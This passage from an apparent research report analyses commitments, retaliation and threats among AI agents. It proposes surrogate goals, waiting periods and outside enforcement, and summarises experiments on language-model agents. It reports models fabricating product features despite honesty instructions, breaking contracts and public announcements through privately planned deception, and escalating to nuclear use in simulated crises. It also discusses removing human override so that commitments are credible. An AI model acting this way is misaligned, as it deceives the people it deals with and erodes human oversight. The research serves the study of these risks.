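*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the power to commit as useful for both good and bad purposes. For example, an agent that can bind itself could credibly promise to erase private information. But ransomware would also become more effective if hackers could guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. People who control automated weapons could back complicated demands with credible threats. AI agents might coerce people by threatening to reveal secrets gathered through surveillance, or coerce other agents by hacking them to cut off their resources. If AI improves cyberattacks faster than defenses, such threats would become easier to make and more common.

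The report also notes that victims can use commitments to defend themselves, for example by refusing all negotiation with extortioners. It therefore holds that people should decide which commitments to allow and where, rather than make AI agents unable to commit. It suggests limiting commitments in high-stakes settings, designing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change, and choosing training data that makes agents less vengeful.

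A commitment may be credible only if no human can step in. An owner who wants to deter attackers then has a reason to remove human control, even though that control is the best protection against mistakes. According to the report, in 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. Keeping a human formally in charge therefore isn't enough if that person has little time and no independent information.

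The invented agent from the start of this report deterred 90% of 20 attacks, retaliated by mistake three times and came out 50 units ahead. Suppose a human reviewer with the power to override the agent would prevent two of the three mistakes without blocking any justified retaliation. The agent would still gain more than 50 units if the reviewer's presence lowered the share of attacks it deterred to 84%, but not if the share fell much further. Whether to keep the reviewer therefore depends on how much attackers discount a threat that a human can stop, and the experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz produced inconsistent results on that question.

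### One policy in thousands of agents

Many AI agents run on the same few models, so a retaliation policy built into one model could operate in thousands of agents at once. Dai's theory applies directly to this case, because copies given the same input return the same output.

A supplier who cheats one copy of an agent and ends up in court learns how all the copies will respond, so a single costly lawsuit could protect thousands of customers. Copies should also find it easy to avoid fighting each other. If two of them play Chicken in exactly the same situation, either both hold and get −10 or both yield and get 3, so they yield. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes similar reasoning, in which an agent avoids aggression because an opponent much like itself would probably make the same choice. This reasoning is less reliable when the copies work for different owners, who give them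 different instructions and information.

The main disadvantage is that copies make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 3% chance of retaliating by mistake on any given day. If their errors are independent, there will be about 30 mistakes a day, and almost never more than 50. If they all run the same model and respond to the same misleading signal, there will be no mistakes on 97 days out of 100 and 1,000 mistakes on each of the other three. The average is still 30 a day, but when mistakes happen every day, owners soon notice the fault and can correct it. When the mistakes all happen together, owners don't discover the fault until 1,000 agents have attacked people who did nothing wrong, many of whom may hit back.

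The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 gives some idea of the speed involved. The American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to the market and to each other. Later research found that these programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The report warns that such synchronized behavior could become much more severe if a few AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. Commitments could also spread a conflict through a network, with each act of retaliation triggering the next agent's commitment.

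If the agents on both sides of a dispute run the same model, they may also both tend to overestimate harm to their owners, and so escalate like the people in the finger-pressing experiment by Shergill and colleagues.

An updateless agent that knows it has copies should take all of this into account, since its choice of policy determines what every copy will do. If 1,000 acts of mistaken retaliation on one day do more than 1,000 times the harm of a single one, a policy that would suit one agent can be bad when every copy follows it. For the most important systems, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that regulators might control whether models update at the same time, limit how many agents interact, or require pauses when the agents' behavior passes certain thresholds. Such pauses would also weaken automatic threats, but the flash crash suggests that without a pause, people may have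 only minutes to intervene.

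## Ways to resist threats without harsh retaliation

An agent that never retaliates can still resist others' demands. It can refuse unfair offers some of the time, redirect threats toward something harmless, wait to see what others have committed to before its own commitment takes effect, or leave punishment to a third party.

### Refusing just often enough

The previous section described an agent that accepts unfair demands just rarely enough that the demander gains less on average from them than from fair ones. Under the same rule, the demander can gain even less from larger demands.

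Suppose two agents have 12 units to divide. One proposes a split, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The responder thinks 6:6 is fair. If the proposer demands 7, the responder accepts with a probability slightly under 6/7, so the proposer gets slightly under 6 on average. If the proposer demands 8, the responder accepts with a probability a little further below 6/8, so the proposer's average is lower still. In this example, each extra unit demanded lowers that average by 0.1.

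| Split (proposer:responder) | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Units lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:6 | 100% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 7:5 | 84% | 5.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 8:4 | 73% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 10:2 | 56% | 5.6 | 1.1 | 5.3 |

A responder who always refused the 7:5 split would destroy all 12 units each time. If it also took revenge, giving up 2 units of its own to destroy 4 of the proposer's, the total loss would be 18. Random refusal, constant refusal and revenge all deter a proposer who correctly predicts the responder's policy and wants as many units as possible. But if the proposer demands 7 anyway, random refusal destroys on average about a tenth as much as revenge.

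The proposer may honestly believe that 7:5 is fair, perhaps because it did more of the work. It can then apply the same rule to a responder that will not take less than 6, by offering 6 slightly less than five times in six. The responder then averages just under 5, the share the proposer thinks is fair. Neither side can gain by exaggerating its idea of fairness, and a refusal gives neither a reason for revenge. In Kokotajlo's example, one AI claimed 67 of 100 units and the other thought 50 was fair. Under this rule they would clash about one time in four instead of every time.

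*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an earlier version that needs no randomness. An agent accepts a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side gets less than it would from a bargain the agent considers fair. Suppose agents A and B will get 8 each if they fail to cooperate. A thinks it is fair for each to get 12, while B thinks A should get 11 and B should get 13. They could settle on 10 for A and 11 for B. Both get more than 8, but each would have gotten one more by accepting the other's idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes this to games with more players, in which each player has a set of outcomes where it does not consider itself exploited.

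When refusing leads to a fight, the agent can refuse less often, because the fight also hurts the threatener. Let *w* be what the threatener gets if the agent gives in, *f* what it would get from a fair deal, and *k* what it loses in a fight. The threat stops paying once the agent refuses more often than

(*w* − *f*) / (*w* + *k*).

If the threatener gains 5 by winning, gains 2 from a fair deal and loses 100 in a fight, the agent needs to refuse only about 3% of the time to deter the threat.

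To use the formula, the agent has to know the threatener's gains and losses. If the threatener would really lose only 10 in a fight, the agent should refuse 20% of the time. If it refuses only 3% of the time, the threatener gets about 4.6 on average, well above the 2 from a fair deal. To be sure that threateners gain nothing by threatening, an agent that knows nothing about them has to refuse every threat, which means fighting everyone who isn't bluffing.

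The agent also has to recognize which demands are threats. For example, a bank that warns a homeowner to pay the mortgage or lose the house will repossess the house for its own benefit, so refusing to pay does not discourage the bank. Others also need some way to learn the agent's policy, because an agent that accepts 84% of the time and one that always accepts usually look the same in a single encounter.

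### Giving a threat a harmless target

An agent that rarely refuses threats is still harmed when a threatener carries one out. A surrogate goal is meant to remove that harm. It is added to an agent so that others threaten that goal instead of what the agent's owner values. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 post by Tobias Baumann.

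*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob makes his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat would cost her the same, and the threat is just as likely to make the agent give in, but Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses and she burns the money.

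Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a market costs Bob $400 and earns Alice $400, and that the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. His agent gives in to 70% of threats and refuses the rest because it wrongly thinks Alice is bluffing. Over 100 such threats, the results are:

| Alice threatens to | Bob's agent gives in | Bob's loss | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run advertisements | 70% of the time | $58,000 | $25,000 |
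| Burn money | 70% of the time | $28,000 | $25,000 |
| Burn money | Never | $0 | −$10,000 |

The surrogate goal saves Bob $30,000 and costs Alice nothing. She is indifferent between the two kinds of threat, so Bob can give her a reason to switch by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertisements. He does not have to estimate how likely she is to make threats, as he would if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone. But extortion remains as profitable as before, and Bob still loses $28,000 by giving in.

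The same approach could make retaliation less destructive. Suppose the supplier in the deposit example leaves its decisions to an agent that is designed to avoid the customer burning $800 as strongly as it avoids a lawsuit. The customer can then threaten to burn the money instead of suing, and the agent has just as much reason to return the deposit. If the agent keeps the deposit anyway, the customer still loses $800, but the supplier avoids the $1,000 cost of a lawsuit.

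### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal can be a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or hold back, with or without an army. If only one country has an army, it gains 5 and the other loses 5, so both commissions arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and lose 3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1.

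Suppose the countries tell their commissions to do without armies but to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each country. The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. But a clash without armies is really worth 1 to each country, and the other outcomes are unchanged. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as one standard solution of the game predicts, these instructions prevent a war in one case out of 16 and raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1. However often the commissions demand the desert, no outcome is worse than the one it replaces.

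This argument assumes that a commission never picks an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options does not change how it chooses among the rest. It also assumes that commissions play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the first assumption becomes implausible if the commissions can make further commitments or play repeatedly. To avoid facing an army unarmed, each country tells its commission to follow the new rules only if the other country has given matching instructions, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army.

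Sometimes one side can make the change alone. In another of their examples, one robot can steal from a shared resource and a second robot can guard it. By default the first steals and the second guards, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner forbids it to steal, and adjusts its goals so that it chooses projects as before, the second robot no longer has a reason to guard. In one case this raises the first owner's result from 2 to 3 and the second owner's from 4 to 5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards from what happened, including promises not to use certain options.

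Improvements are easier to find if the parties can pay each other. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 9 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 3. Before driving, they write their choices on paper and commit to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote.

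| What the drivers write | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

When both drivers write "dare," they crash only 5 times in 12 and otherwise swerve. When only one writes "dare," the other concedes completely, which is worth 8 to the first driver and nothing to the other. The first driver then pays the other enough to produce the new payoffs. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers' incentives are unchanged.

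Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how drivers could replace a crash with a payment to an outsider. Suppose a crash leaves the two drivers with a combined −18 and every other outcome gives them 6. They agree never to crash, but if both write "dare," they pay the outsider 24, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would have. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each driver dares one time in six, that right is worth about 0.67 on average, and the drivers keep what the outsider paid for it whatever they write.

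To see how often improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments in these games made improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among them a harder bargaining problem, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

### Whether the other side would agree

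Everyone gains from a safe Pareto improvement if they otherwise bargain as before, but they may bargain differently. The last row of Bob and Alice's table shows why. Once Alice threatens only to burn money, refusing costs Bob nothing, so he is tempted to make his agent refuse every time. Alice would then lose $10,000 instead of gaining $25,000. If she expects this, she will keep threatening to run the advertisements.

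The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that might reassure her. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not joined the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a disputed resource whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the rival would stay out. It meets the first condition but not the second, because the prospect of a harmless conflict led it to demand more.

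Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary. If it is, the order of decisions matters. An agent that already has the surrogate goal will set its demands carefully, because it cares about the threats they may provoke. An owner who sets the demands first, knowing that the threats will soon be harmless, has less reason for restraint.

The sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which brings back the original bargaining problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an agent could accept whichever one the other side prefers, because even an improvement that favors the other side often removes the worst outcome. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that make their usual demands and look for a less harmful outcome only if those demands clash. For example, they could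 agree to honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to join such an arrangement, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. But the agents must commit simultaneously and be able to check how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. They must also believe that rivals who stay out won't bargain harder against those who join.

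A rule set early can accidentally prevent these arrangements. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible protection against misbehavior. If a war between AIs then made it impossible to reach any human, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal that might have limited the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes an exception for that case, but this would be risky because the AI would have to judge for itself when the exception applied.

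### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat, in this case a threat to burn money, like an ordinary threat to harm someone. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with equally expensive versions of the two threats, and compared how often a model gave in to each. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumors. In the other version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

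Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on example responses worked much better, and so did splitting the task into three separate requests. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the message as an ordinary threat, and then it answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. The rewritten version gave no sign that the original threat was harmless, so the model had no reason to give in less readily than usual.

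This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations where the model could stop money from burning, it changed the model's decisions by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. Side effects matter because an agent that tried to stop money from burning in ordinary situations would waste its owner's resources on a goal that exists only to attract threats.

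The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. Some were inclined never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions to get sensible baseline behavior. The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. The results are good evidence that a designer can build the behavior, but nobody in the experiment played the threatener, so it is still unknown whether real threateners would trust the agent and switch targets.

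### Commitments with a waiting period

Some clashes in a commitment race happen because two agents bind themselves before either has seen what the other did. The proposed Boomerang protocol tries to prevent this with a shared system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body. Every commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, during which its owner can withdraw it.

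Two drivers are playing Chicken, for example. Each loses 100 in a crash, gains 10 by daring when the other swerves, and loses 20 by swerving. One second into the game, the first driver commits to daring. The other driver makes the same commitment a second later, before noticing the first driver's commitment. Without a delay, they would crash.

Under the protocol, each driver has about a minute to submit a final decision, which nobody can read until the delay is over. Only the second driver to commit may make this decision depend on the other's. The second driver therefore does best to withdraw if the first goes ahead, which loses 20 instead of 100, and to go ahead if the first withdraws, which gains 10. The first driver can foresee this and goes ahead, so the second swerves.

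The second driver might then think of a better deal, in which both stop and the second publicly admits that the first is braver and pays 1 unit. The first driver would get 11 instead of 10, and the second would lose 1 instead of 20. To allow such deals, the protocol lets a later driver invite the earlier one to make a decision depend on the new offer.

The decisions have to be secret because a driver who could reveal one early would in effect be bound early, and the race would start again. Anyone who learns a decision before the deadline may therefore cancel the commitment. Even so, the protocol moves the race to the beginning, where registering first is still an advantage. It could also create a race to submit the sealed decision, since a driver who submits immediately is probably not planning to withdraw. A rule against submitting too early would fix that. Drivers could also make last-minute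 offers, and rejecting one may leave no time for another.

Drivers could also get around the protocol. A driver could announce a decision publicly and pay a trustworthy go-between to seal it, so that nobody else could prove they knew it early. A driver could also ignore the first driver's priority to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The biggest difficulty is probably getting everyone to use the protocol, since an agent that can commit elsewhere immediately has an advantage over those that wait.

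For retaliation commitments, the delay would be most useful before any dispute begins. Two AIs with different definitions of bullying could compare them and find where they conflict while both can still withdraw. The protocol would not protect against an attacker who never registers anything.

### Leaving punishment to someone else

Outside enforcement can make private retaliation unnecessary. Reliable police did this in the simulation by Nowak and colleagues, and mediators sometimes did it among the Nuer. In the deposit example, the customer could pay the $500 to a third party that releases it only when the goods arrive. If one supplier in 20 would otherwise keep the deposit, the customer would lose an average of $25 per order, so the arrangement is worth any fee below $25. It works even if the supplier cannot predict anything about the customer, but the third party must be able to tell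 whether the supplier kept its promise.

Often nobody can check whether an agent's claims are true. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace in which language models wrote product listings for competing merchants. Under pressure to win sales, the models invented features, with fabrication rates of 63% to 80% even when they were instructed to be honest. The only evidence available to the marketplace was buyers' complaints, some of which came from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake.

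The researchers designed a penalty that lowers a seller's rating according to its complaints but ignores a certain number of them. If *r* is the seller's rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and *D* is the share of buyers who complain, the penalty is

*c* × (1 + *λr*) × (*D* − *τ*), or zero if *D* is below *τ*.

The marketplace sets the margin for error, *τ*, slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints (*τ* is about 7.5% in the study). It estimates that rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works as long as enough sellers are nearly honest. *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. *λ*, about 3.6 here, makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers trust them more and are less likely to notice a lie.

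Suppose *c* is 1 and 12% of a seller's buyers complain, which is 4.5 percentage points over the margin. A seller with a five-star rating loses about one star, and a seller with a one-star rating loses about 0.4 of a star. An honest seller loses nothing if 5% of buyers complain by mistake.

Yang and colleagues compared this penalty with others in simulated markets of 30 merchants over five rounds. They used four models, repeated the simulation with 30 different markets, and measured what share of its normal sales an honest seller kept.

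| Penalty | Honest seller's sales |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Proportional to all complaints | 91% |
| Three established reputation systems | 96% each |
| New penalty without the margin for error | 89% |
| New penalty with the margin for error | 100% |

The penalty with the margin also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. Like forgiveness in a noisy prisoner's dilemma, the margin prevents mistaken retaliation but lets a little cheating go unpunished. A marketplace can set the margin better than a single victim can, because it can compare complaints across many sales. The margin is less reliable for small sellers. An honest seller with 20 sales and a 5% chance of a mistaken complaint on each would exceed it about a quarter of the time, while one with 1,000 sales almost never would.

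The penalty protected buyers partly by reducing dishonest merchants' sales, but by itself it barely changed how much the models lied. They became more honest only when a program also reminded them, after each fall in their rating, to reconsider what they had recently changed. When the reminder stayed in place for later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Explaining the penalty in the instructions had much less effect. Like the simulated thieves, these models had to learn from punishment, but they needed help to connect the penalty with what they had done. A real marketplace may not be able to make merchants install such a reminder.

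A merchant could also try to lie just enough to stay within the margin. When the researchers told models to do this, the models lied too much and lost their ratings. A merchant that calculated the margin perfectly would escape punishment but could mislead only about 2% of buyers, or about 9% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. The system stops working when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

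The study did not include merchants who work together. Rivals could coordinate false complaints to push an honest seller over the margin, then demand money to stop. To keep rivals from using its penalty for extortion, the marketplace would need a way to check who is complaining.

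## How language model agents retaliate in tests

The language models in the marketplace simulation had no way to retaliate when buyers' complaints reduced their sales. Other experiments give language models that ability. A commitment to retaliate is useful to such an agent only if the agent actually retaliates, others foresee this, and the prospect deters them from attacking. Most of the experiments provide evidence on only one of these conditions, and no designer deliberately committed a language model to retaliate in any of them.

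### Whether the agents hit back

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models released in 2026 on 180 catering contracts. The model acted as customer or supplier, with payments and deliveries alternating over 11 weeks. The other party was always a program. One program kept to the contract until the model broke it and then withdrew, while another never paid or delivered anything.

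| Model | Answered a breach, as customer | Answered a breach, as supplier | Broke the contract first, as supplier | Average loss to a customer who never paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 100% | 42% | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.2% | 100% | 16% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 29% | 0 |

When the other party breached an agreement, the models nearly always breached in return, though two of them were slow to stop supplying a customer who never paid. A supplier saves money by not cooking for someone who doesn't pay, so an agent that only maximized profit would retaliate in the same way. In the deposit example, this is like canceling the next order rather than suing at a loss.

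The models also broke many contracts that the other side was honoring. Bad luck with supplies explains few of these breaches, since a program that always tried to comply broke first in only 3% of its games as supplier. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once it had received all the food. In another case, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then stopped. Both waited until the other side had little left to withhold. This suggests that the prospect of losing a partner's cooperation restrains these models until near the end, when it stops working, just as the chain store's threats do in the last town.

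The breach rate fell sharply, to between 3% and 13%, when Sajja and colleagues told the models either not to break a contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again. The models also earned less, because much of their advantage over the honest program had come from cheating.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found almost no retaliation. It tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model family small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware. The models played ten rounds of the common-pool game described earlier, and each player received 20 tokens per round. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from any of them.

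Models that received more punishment in one round did not tend to give more in the next, as they would have if they were retaliating. The correlation between the two was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. In three of the six sizes, players who contributed more also received more punishment. Two of those three showed this pattern in the first round, before there was any punishment to retaliate against. The largest model instead punished players who contributed little. Teo treats these results about who was punished as provisional, because they changed with the model's size and the wording of the prompt.

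The option to punish also failed to increase cooperation. It lowered contributions in the last round by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, whereas it raised them by about 12 in the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Teo's punishment prompt listed only what each player had contributed in that round, and the models were told that their targets would not know who had punished them. A model therefore couldn't identify who had punished it, and the prompt included no reminder that it had been punished at all. In the contract tests, each model dealt with one known partner and could see that partner's breach. Teo's players also gave up a token each time they punished, while a supplier who stops delivering saves money. The models in the contract tests were about two years newer and far more capable. Any of these differences might explain why the results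 differ, but the missing information would be enough by itself.

Tournaments with other old models support that explanation. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the same payoffs used earlier in this report. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo (released in 2023), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku (all 2024), and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). Each model saw the history of its match with its current opponent. The Gemini models retaliated against defectors and exploited opponents who always cooperated. OpenAI's models were more trusting, and Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, often returning to cooperation after an opponent had exploited it. So models about as old as Teo's responded to harm when they could see who had caused it.

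The models differed most in how they treated opponents they were unlikely to meet again. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round, and the models knew that probability.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

When most matches lasted a single round, players had little chance to retaliate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time. Payne and Alloui-Cros also gave successful players more places in the tournament and the others fewer. In the harshest tournament, Gemini went from 2 of the 24 places to 16, and GPT-4o mini lost all of its places. Forgiveness hurt players less when matches were long. In a tournament made up mostly of language models, Claude 3 Haiku grew from 4 places to 5, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4 to 3.

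### Whether others foresee it

The same tournaments included a program called Grim Trigger, which answers a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match. This commitment to retaliate should deter anyone who knows about it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash could learn of it only by defecting. The threat therefore could not deter Gemini's first defection, and after that mutual cooperation could not resume. Gemini cooperated in 70% of rounds against Grim Trigger, compared with 79% against a more forgiving program, and earned an average of 22 points a match instead of 38. The comparison rests on 20 matches of random length against each program.

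*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) measured how well models predict each other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model forecast the other's next move, publicly announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first use of nuclear weapons at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

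In games without a deadline, the models' forecasts were fairly accurate. Claude's missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models relied heavily on their opponents' past behavior, so the forecasts failed when a deadline changed that behavior. GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline that it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and the median of its most extreme moves rose from 175 to 900.

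In one of these games, GPT-5.2 issued warnings for 18 turns and repeatedly did less than it had threatened. Gemini noted this record and forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 had been willing to go that far if cornered, but Gemini didn't believe this, so it wasn't deterred. An agent that retaliates only over grave matters has the same problem, because its conduct in minor disputes leads others to underestimate how it would respond to a grave one.

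### Whether threats made opponents back down

In Payne's simulated crises, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes, and after only 18% of the moves that were actual nuclear strikes or something more extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The few threats that succeeded came mostly from models that had already shown they would act.

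Payne concludes that threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. The figures support this for threats made during a crisis, but they are weaker evidence about deterrence in general. They don't include how often an opponent would have de-escalated without a threat. Many of the threats were meant to win territory, which makes them closer to extortion than to deterrence. In some scenarios, leaders were also told that the opportunity might never return, and every scenario began after any earlier deterrence had failed.

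A reputation for keeping one's word did not help much either. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve "highly credible" more often than any other model's, but they escalated against it because they expected it to show restraint. Two copies of Claude, both with high credibility, reached nuclear use on the fourth turn of their game and finished on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, but their game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear posturing. Each of these two matchups was played only once. The results fit Myerson's point that an agent has to be predictable both in retaliating when provoked and in holding back otherwise. GPT-5.2 was predictable only in holding back. Claude's minor moves matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its moves between 200 and 500 points went further than it had announced.

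Payne also included accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when an accident turned GPT-5.2's already extreme moves into full-scale attacks. Its opponent could not tell that GPT-5.2 had not chosen a full-scale attack, so a policy of matching every attack would have led it to retaliate as if the accident were deliberate.

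Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, studied a simpler conflict. Two agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the possible results for an agent were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while under attack. The study tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini (2025) and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini from 2026 or earlier. It ran 80 games under each set of rules.

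| Rules | Games with an attack | Attacks that came in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |
| Three agents | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Known length of ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |

The prospect of talking, or perhaps just the mention of it in their instructions, seems to have made the agents less aggressive. Nearly all the attacks came in the first period, and agents could read each other's messages only from the following period on. The drop in early attacks, from 51 without messages to 33 with them, therefore happened before any agent had read a message. Chupilkin attributes the benefit of communication to signaling and reciprocity, and some messages do look useful. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that either side should announce an attack one round in advance, so that neither need fear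 a surprise. But after the first period, peace held in 28 of 29 games without messages and in 46 of 47 games with them, which left little room for messages to help.

A victim in this game never gets another turn, so the game shows how the models behave when retaliation is impossible. Many struck first for fear that the other agent would. When they knew which period was the last, they often reasoned backward from it to an immediate attack, as in the chain-store paradox. But the models varied a lot: GPT-5's games ended in an attack 96% of the time across all the rules, while Sonnet's never did in the two-agent games of unknown length. A version in which the victim survives and can strike back would test deterrence properly.

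Deterrence also works only if the attacker responds to the size and likelihood of a loss, and not every model does. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, from 2025, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20, from 2026. Six players could pay into a shared fund, and if it fell short, a disaster might destroy their remaining savings. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk. Several could work out which choice was more profitable, but their contributions hardly changed.

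Here the fixed habit was to cooperate, so there was nothing to deter. Threats of retaliation would not deter an agent with an equally fixed habit of attacking, because raising *p* or *L* would not change what it did. Instructions did change the models' behavior, though. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff counted, most of them contributed less at zero risk, and GPT-5.6 Luna began to contribute little when the risk was low and a fair share when it was high. Sajja and colleagues had told their agents to maximize their own results, which may be why those agents timed their breaches so carefully.

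### Broken promises and empty threats

A threat of costly retaliation is a kind of promise that the agent has an incentive to break when it is time to retaliate. Experiments on whether models keep promises therefore help show whether their threats are credible.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released between late 2024 and late 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers told each model that it had publicly announced a certain action and what the other players had announced, then let it choose what to do. On average, the models broke from the announced action in 56.6% of cases, from 29% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most models usually did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

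The experimenters had chosen the announcements, so a model might reasonably not have treated them as binding. Each game also lasted only one round. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed both limits in *When Agents Lie*. Groups of five agents played ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026.

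How often a model broke its announcements depended on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of them in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15% in one where the group's reward depended on whoever worked least. Across games, Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 62% and Llama's from 10% to 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the model's private plan included the deception more than 90% of the time.

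Not all of the broken announcements were selfish. In the restaurant game, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Some models also changed with experience. In the same game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, while GPT-5.2 kept breaking nearly all of its announcements for ten rounds.

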